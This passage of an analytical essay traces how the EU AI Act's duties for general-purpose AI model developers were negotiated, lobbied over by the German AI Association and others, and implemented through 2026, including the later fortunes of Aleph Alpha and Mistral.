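The negotiators reached a deal on 8 December, after about 36 hours of talks. The three governments did not get their plan. The final law places binding duties on developers of all general-purpose AI models and heavier ones on developers of models with systemic risk. Genna (2024) sets out most of these duties in *The regulation of foundation models in the EU AI Act*.

Every developer has to

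- write technical documentation for the AI Office, the Commission's new supervisory body;
- give downstream companies the information they need to build on the model;
- have a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data.

Developers of free and open-source models do not have to provide the documentation, unless their models pose a systemic risk. For models with systemic risk, a developer must also

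- evaluate the model by state-of-the-art methods, including red-teaming;
- assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level;
- report serious incidents;
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattacks.

The law presumes that models above the compute threshold of 10^25 operations pose a systemic risk, but the Commission can also decide that a model above the threshold does not pose one or that a model below it does. Genna considers the legal definition of systemic risk nearly circular. It covers risks specific to "high-impact capabilities", which are defined as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. He thinks this gives the Commission so much discretion that it could conduct industrial policy by choosing which models to classify as systemic risks.

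Parts of the non-paper survived in a different form. The required documentation resembles a model card, and developers can use codes of practice to show that they comply. But they now have legal duties to comply with, and the Commission can fine them up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The watchdogs' press release exaggerated when it described general-purpose AI as "largely exempted". They were right that the Act dropped the Parliament's broad duty on every developer to reduce risks to fundamental rights, and that the stricter tier covered few models at first. By their account, GPT-4 was the only model above the threshold in March 2024.

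The association came closer to getting what it had asked for in November. Developers now had a list of minimum requirements, including information for downstream companies. But the association had failed to prevent the tiers and the compute threshold, and the copyright rules went further than it wanted. In *EU AI Act* (2023), dated 10 December, the German AI Association welcomed the deal as a "decisive step" towards legal certainty and noted that it was in some respects lighter than the Parliament's original position. It still objected to training compute as a measure of risk, given the trend towards smaller models, and found many of the additional criteria too vague for developers to plan with.

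Robert Kilian, a board member of the association, said that the association would closely examine the final text's rules on sharing information, because industry would adopt AI widely only if the burden was fairly distributed. He regretted that the negotiators had made no commitment to EU research funding. Bienert doubted that regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test products under an authority's supervision, would be enough to help developers bring their products to market.

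Aleph Alpha said it "moderately" welcomed the compromise. It expected the changes to prevent overregulation in some areas, but worried that undefined legal terms would hurt smaller developers. On 24 January 2024, Andrulis was still warning that the Act could divert founders' energy from innovation to compliance, according to Bloomberg Law's *Aleph Alpha CEO Warns Big Tech May Use Dominance to Control AI* (2024). Six days later, he called the Act "not horrible" and earlier drafts "much worse", according to Clark's *EU’s AI Act is 'not horrible,' Aleph Alpha CEO says* (2024).

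Corporate Europe Observatory quotes a warmer remark by Andrulis, that the current version was "fine" after "a lot of work" had improved it at the last moment. Arthur Mensch, the head of Mistral, told *Le Monde* that the final Act was "perfectly manageable". The two remarks fit the watchdogs' view that the companies had achieved much of what they wanted, and show that developers could accept binding duties and two tiers, provided the stricter tier began well above their own models. In November, Eulerpool quotes Andrulis as still thinking the outcome might be "existential" for his company.

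### The association's warning to the German government

The member states still had to approve the deal. In mid-December, Germany, France, Italy, Poland, Hungary and Finland declined to commit before seeing the full text, according to ANSA's *6 EU states including Italy put brakes on AI rules* (2023). Together these six could have blocked the law. In late January the German government had still not settled its position.

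On 26 January KI Bundesverband (2024) reacted "with some astonishment" to the debate in Berlin. The association criticised parts of the text, especially the definition of AI, and wanted quick amendments and clarifications once the Act had passed. It also thought surveillance of public spaces was a security policy matter that other bodies should settle separately. But it asked whether the Act's failure might do more collateral damage than its adoption. It argued that the European elections and the formation of a new Commission would delay any second attempt, and that companies in conventional industries could face months of uncertainty over whether and how to introduce AI products. It said the government had to consider whether a political signal was worth the delay and uncertainty.

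The association had therefore come to defend a law that imposed binding duties on developers, against a government that had tried to spare them. This fit its wish for legal certainty and the interests of its members, who mostly used other companies' models. The member states' ambassadors approved the text on 2 February 2024, and the Parliament followed on 13 March.

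## The case for binding duties, and what the evidence since 2023 shows

Supporters of binding duties on model developers argued mainly against the three governments, Aleph Alpha and the large American companies. Their main texts do not mention the German AI Association, although its 2023 statements contain answers to most of their points.

### The critics' arguments

In April 2023, while the Parliament was still drafting its position, eight experts published a policy brief on general-purpose AI, supported by 57 other people and organisations. They included Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, an American research group, and Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face, a company that publishes models itself. According to the Mozilla Foundation, the experts argued that a developer's choices about data and design create risks that carry over into products others build on the model. They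 said downstream companies lack the access and resources to remove these risks, so nobody can deal with them effectively at the application stage. They therefore argued that developers should be accountable for their choices and should not be able to escape responsibility with a standard legal disclaimer.

This is too strong as a general rule. A company that uses a model to extract figures from invoices can check them against its orders and will catch many of the model's errors without knowing how it was trained, but a start-up that screens job applicants with someone else's model has no such check.

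The association answered that developers have little control over what others do with a model. By November 2023 it wanted developers to give customers enough documentation to manage their risks, whereas the brief called for developers to reduce the risks themselves. Documentation can disclose a model's bias but doesn't remove it. The brief also warned that narrow test methods could turn into box-ticking, which is a fair objection to the standard bench tests the association had proposed in July.

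Daniel Privitera of KIRA, a Berlin centre for AI risks and impacts, wanted strict rules only for the most capable models. KIRA reports in the Bundestag's lobby register that it campaigned for binding transparency and evaluation duties, with responsibility on the providers of general-purpose AI and not just on its users. Privitera's proposal avoids much of the association's economic objection, since small European developers would have escaped the strict rules. The association replied that training compute was the wrong measure of which models were most capable. After the December deal, KIRA urged the German government to approve the text in the Council. By late January the association was also warning the government against letting the Act fail, so the two were on the same side at the vote.

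On 21 November 2023, Netzwerk Autorenrechte's *Offener Brief zur Haltung Deutschlands zur geplanten KI-Grundverordnung* appealed to Scholz, Habeck and Wissing on behalf of 15 associations of writers and translators in Germany, Austria and Switzerland. The signatories accused the German government of protecting companies that profit from other people's books and data, and objected that "mandatory self-regulation" carried no penalties for breaches of copyright or data protection.

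That objection does not account for copyright and data protection law, which carry their own penalties and would have applied in any case. The argument for the duty to disclose was stronger. A novelist can hardly enforce her rights against a developer if she cannot find out whether it used her novel. The association wanted developers to have to prove only that they complied with existing law, which would have satisfied an authority but would not have told the novelist whether her book had been used.

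Jascha Bareis and the Berlin group AlgorithmWatch were more concerned with fundamental rights and outside scrutiny. In Verfassungsblog's *BigTech's Efforts to Derail the AI Act* (2023), Bareis argued that security gaps and discriminatory biases in a foundation model can spread into health care, education and credit scoring. He dismissed the three governments' plan as lofty principles without external checks or sanctions. This was somewhat unfair, since the plan allowed for later sanctions, but he was right that it required no such checks. The European AI Forum had accepted outside scrutiny of closed models, but neither it nor the association wanted a general duty on all developers to reduce risks to fundamental rights.

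Bareis also counted Aleph Alpha and Mistral among the "BigTech" companies that had the necessary infrastructure. But both were start-ups, and LEAM grew out of complaints about a lack of computing capacity. His better point was that the governments' plan would shift the costs of compliance and liability from developers to thousands of public agencies and smaller companies. The association had made nearly the same complaint five days earlier.

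He answered the argument about international competition by pointing to the United States, where President Biden had just ordered developers of powerful models to report their safety tests. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, which weakened his answer.

Bareis quotes a letter that AI experts sent to the German government on 28 November 2023, warning that an Act without foundation models "would be regarded as a historic failure". Like the authors' letter, it was addressed to the government. The association's statement two days later did not defend the plan that the experts opposed.

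### What the duties cost

In June 2023, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues at Stanford University graded ten developers against the Parliament's text in *Do Foundation Model Providers Comply with the Draft EU AI Act?* They chose 12 requirements that could be judged from public information, and these included describing data sources, summarising copyrighted training data, reporting energy use and documenting the model for downstream companies. Each requirement was worth up to four points, for a maximum of 48. The open model BLOOM came first with 36 points, and OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 25. Aleph Alpha's Luminous came last with 5, just below Anthropic's Claude with 7.

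Aleph Alpha was therefore far from complying, which helps explain why Andrulis fought Article 28b so hard. Being small or European does not fully explain the low score, since Anthropic had far more money and did almost as badly, while BLOOM came from an international research project that had trained it on a public supercomputer in France. The grades reflect what developers had published, and the developers probably already had much of the missing information. Writing it down would have been fairly cheap, though publishing it might have helped competitors or invited copyright lawsuits. The grades do not show what it would have cost to reduce risks, the most open-ended of the Parliament's duties.

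The published cost estimates mostly concern other parts of the Act. The European AI Forum's *Digital Omnibus (Digital Package on Simplification)* (2025) puts the cost of preparing a single high-risk system at "tens of thousands of euros", without giving a source. Companies that sell software for hiring or credit scoring bear this cost, but a developer of a general-purpose model does not unless it also sells such a system.

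KI Bundesverband's *Statement of the German AI Association on the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) measures the AI Act's burden by the savings of up to €1 billion a year that the Commission expected from simpler rules. However, that figure was for the Commission's whole digital package, which also changes the rules on data and cybersecurity.

The association also cites two anonymous interviews from a study for the Bertelsmann Stiftung. In one, an industrial AI company complains of spending "enormous resources" on staff and consultants without adding value to its product. In the other, a legal technology company counts about a thousand pages of applicable rules, which it says is more than a small organisation can study. The association calls these cases representative, but two interviews cannot establish that. Robert Kilian, who co-wrote the study, also sits on the association's board. The interviews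 do make it plausible that small companies struggle with the Act as a whole.

Most of the association's members are unlikely to have a developer's duties. A company that modifies someone else's model takes on such duties only if it changes the model significantly. The Commission's threshold is a modification that uses more than a third of the computation that went into the original, according to a March 2026 client alert from the law firm Quinn Emanuel. For the 70-billion-parameter model in the earlier example, the limit would be 2.8 × 10^23 operations, or about three weeks of computation on a thousand A100 chips at half speed. A start-up that tunes a model on its own customer records would normally stay far below that.

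### What happened to the European developers

The executives who signed the open letter of June 2023 predicted that companies would leave and investors would withdraw. Aleph Alpha's history at first seems to support their prediction. The company announced more than $500 million from investors such as the Schwarz Group, Bosch and SAP in late 2023, while negotiators were still arguing about the company's duties. Less than three years later, it agreed to merge into Cohere, a Canadian developer.

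According to The Decoder's *Cohere takes over Aleph Alpha*, the headline sum included research, business and licensing commitments as well as equity. *Cohere and Aleph Alpha agree to merge in reported $20B deal* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that Aleph Alpha had raised only about $126 million in venture capital. In September 2024 the company stopped competing to build ever larger language models and turned to a platform on which customers could also run other companies' models. Andrulis argued that building a purely European language model was no longer a viable business. He had to step down as chief executive in October 2025, and Aleph Alpha cut about 50 jobs in early 2026. Cohere and Aleph Alpha signed the merger agreement on 16 September 2026, subject to regulatory approval.

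The turn away from large models came 11 months before the Act's duties for general-purpose models applied. Investors may have priced in the rules earlier, but commercial pressures explain the decision better. The AI Now Institute wrote in 2024 that training was becoming more expensive, and that customers had less reason to pay for a subscription to a smaller company's model because Meta was giving away its Llama models. European developers also lacked investors on the scale of Microsoft, Google and Amazon, and depended on their cloud platforms to reach many customers. The institute is a critic of the industry, but its account fits the change of business model that Andrulis announced.

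It also fits the shortages that the LEAM feasibility study named. Customers were a further problem, and the state has since stepped in. The Decoder reports that Aleph Alpha's contracts with the German digital ministry and the state of Baden-Württemberg were a major attraction for Cohere, and that the German government plans to be an anchor customer of the merged company. The Schwarz Group is to provide $600 million and the cloud platform.

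Aleph Alpha is still subject to the AI Act after the merger, and it still trains models. LeMagIT's *Kolibri* (2026) reports on the company's open model for German organisations. The model is not the most capable of its kind, but the company promotes it for its German and its compliance with European law. Two years earlier, the AI Now Institute had noticed that European companies were presenting compliance as a reason to buy from them. If customers will pay for compliance, the rules bring European developers some revenue as well as costs.

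Mistral was subject to the same law and did much better, so the law cannot explain the difference between the two companies. In September 2026 Mistral raised €3 billion at a valuation of more than €21 billion, nearly double the previous one, according to Euronews' *French start-up Mistral AI raises €3 billion in Samsung-led round* (2026). Mistral called it the largest equity round ever completed by a European technology company. This is hard to reconcile with the prediction that investors would abandon European foundation models. Public money played a part, since the Commission's Scaleup Europe Fund co-led the round with Samsung, according to Stanciuc's *Mistral raises €3bn at a €21bn valuation* (2026). Mistral might also have raised more under lighter rules, and a comparison of two companies cannot exclude this.

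Lengoo, a Berlin translation company that signed the Forum's October 2023 statement with Aleph Alpha, has filed for bankruptcy, according to Slator's *Translation AI Agency Lengoo Files for Bankruptcy*. It had raised $34 million by February 2021 and then built AI into its service. Its failure is poor evidence about rules for model developers, because general-purpose models had meanwhile become good at translation and were probably a more direct threat to its business than such rules.

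### A voluntary code with a law behind it

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. Three weeks earlier, the Commission had issued a voluntary Code of Practice to help developers comply. It contains 12 commitments in three chapters. The transparency chapter provides a standard form for documenting a model. Under the copyright chapter, developers agree to respect rights holders' instructions when they collect data from the web. The third chapter, on safety and security, is only for developers of models with systemic risk.

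By March 2026, according to Quinn Emanuel, the signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI, as well as Aleph Alpha and Mistral. Meta said it would not sign, and xAI signed only the safety chapter.

The two European developers that had lobbied hardest against binding rules accepted the Code, while Meta, one of the largest American companies, refused it. This does not show that voluntary codes are enough, because the benefits of signing depend on the law. Signing makes it easier for a developer to demonstrate compliance and may reduce a later fine. Meta still has the same legal duties and must prove in some other way that it meets them. Under the three governments' 2023 plan, a developer that ignored the code would at first have risked only bad publicity.

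Large companies may also have influenced what the Code requires. Kroet's *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* describes an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, based on interviews and lobby papers. The two groups found that model developers, including 15 American companies, attended special workshops with the chairs of the drafting groups. Civil society groups and small companies were mostly limited to using emojis to vote on questions and comments in an online tool. The Commission denied that anyone had received structural favours. Such unequal access could also have hurt the association's members, since downstream companies depend on the transparency chapter.

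The Commission gained the power to fine developers only in August 2026, after the duties took effect, and models that were on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Quinn Emanuel expected the authorities to begin with cooperation, partly because the EU was trying to become more competitive. It is therefore too early to judge whether the threat of fines changes what developers do. The Code's reception is some evidence that European developers can build models under binding duties, but the hardest cases, in which the Commission and a developer disagree about a model's risks, may be yet to come.

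### What the association asked for in 2025 and 2026

On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed its "digital omnibus", a package of amendments to several digital laws. The main change to the AI Act would postpone the duties for high-risk systems until technical standards were ready. Mondaq reports that the Commission also wanted its AI Office alone to supervise certain systems built on general-purpose models.

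The association welcomed the proposal the same day. KI Bundesverband's *Digital Omnibus stärkt europäische KI-Unternehmen* (2025) calls the delay a long-standing demand and does not mention general-purpose models. Abbou, as president of the European AI Forum, made the same case. By then the association's main concern was the high-risk rules, as one would expect of a body whose members mostly build applications.

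In its March 2026 statement, the association returned to general-purpose models and asked lawmakers to delete the compute threshold. It argued that efficient models now match the abilities of much larger ones, so the threshold catches harmless models and misses dangerous ones. Under its proposal, the Commission would instead classify models by the broader criteria in an annex to the Act, such as the number of parameters, the quality or size of the dataset and the number of registered users. The AI Board, in which the member states sit, would publish indicative values for these criteria and update them regularly.

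The problem with the threshold is real, but the association's remedy conflicts with its request elsewhere in the same statement for fixed dates for the high-risk duties. It wants those dates because companies cannot plan around a decision left to the Commission's discretion. Without a threshold, developers could not plan either, because they could not calculate before training whether the stricter duties were likely to apply. The association also objects that the threshold needs constant revision, but the AI Board's guidance would need it just as much.

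| | Association in 2023 | Association in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | Opposed compute as a measure of risk | Delete the threshold and use broader criteria |
| Codes of practice | Did not recommend them | Supports them for labelling AI-generated content, with binding rules if they fail |
| Penalties | No position in its November statement | Time to correct a first breach made in good faith |
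| Small companies | Should get information from model developers | Should also be safe from large customers who pass on their duties by contract |

On penalties, the association has moved closer to the three governments' 2023 plan, which also gave companies a chance to correct breaches before any sanction. But the grace period would now be part of a law with binding duties and fines. The association also wanted the cybersecurity duty for models with systemic risk to cover only dangers specific to AI, leaving the rest to the EU's general cybersecurity laws.

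However, it opposed deleting the duty to assess a high-risk system's effects on fundamental rights and the duty to make staff competent in AI.

The Forum was less careful about the interests of downstream companies. In its October 2025 statement, it wanted to limit the liability of non-commercial open-source developers and leave compliance to those who deploy their models commercially. This protects researchers and volunteers, who could hardly pay for compliance. But a start-up that builds on a free model would be responsible for faults it did not cause, which the association had warned against in November 2023.

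Germany's federal cabinet adopted a draft implementing law on 10 February 2026. KI Bundesverband's *AI Act Durchführungsgesetz* (2026), a message to members, welcomes the choice of the Federal Network Agency as central authority and contact point. It also welcomes a rule under which a plan to test a high-risk system in real conditions counts as approved if the authority does not reply within 30 days. The association's main complaint was that a company selling AI to schools might have to deal with 16 state authorities. It asked for a single contact point, uniform enforcement, templates for small companies and a clear line between the AI Act and data protection law.

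Aleph Alpha made similar requests. According to its Lobbyregister entry, *Aleph Alpha GmbH*, as updated in July 2026, the company is still a member of the association and asks for uniform implementation with little bureaucracy. It no longer lists exempting model developers among its aims.
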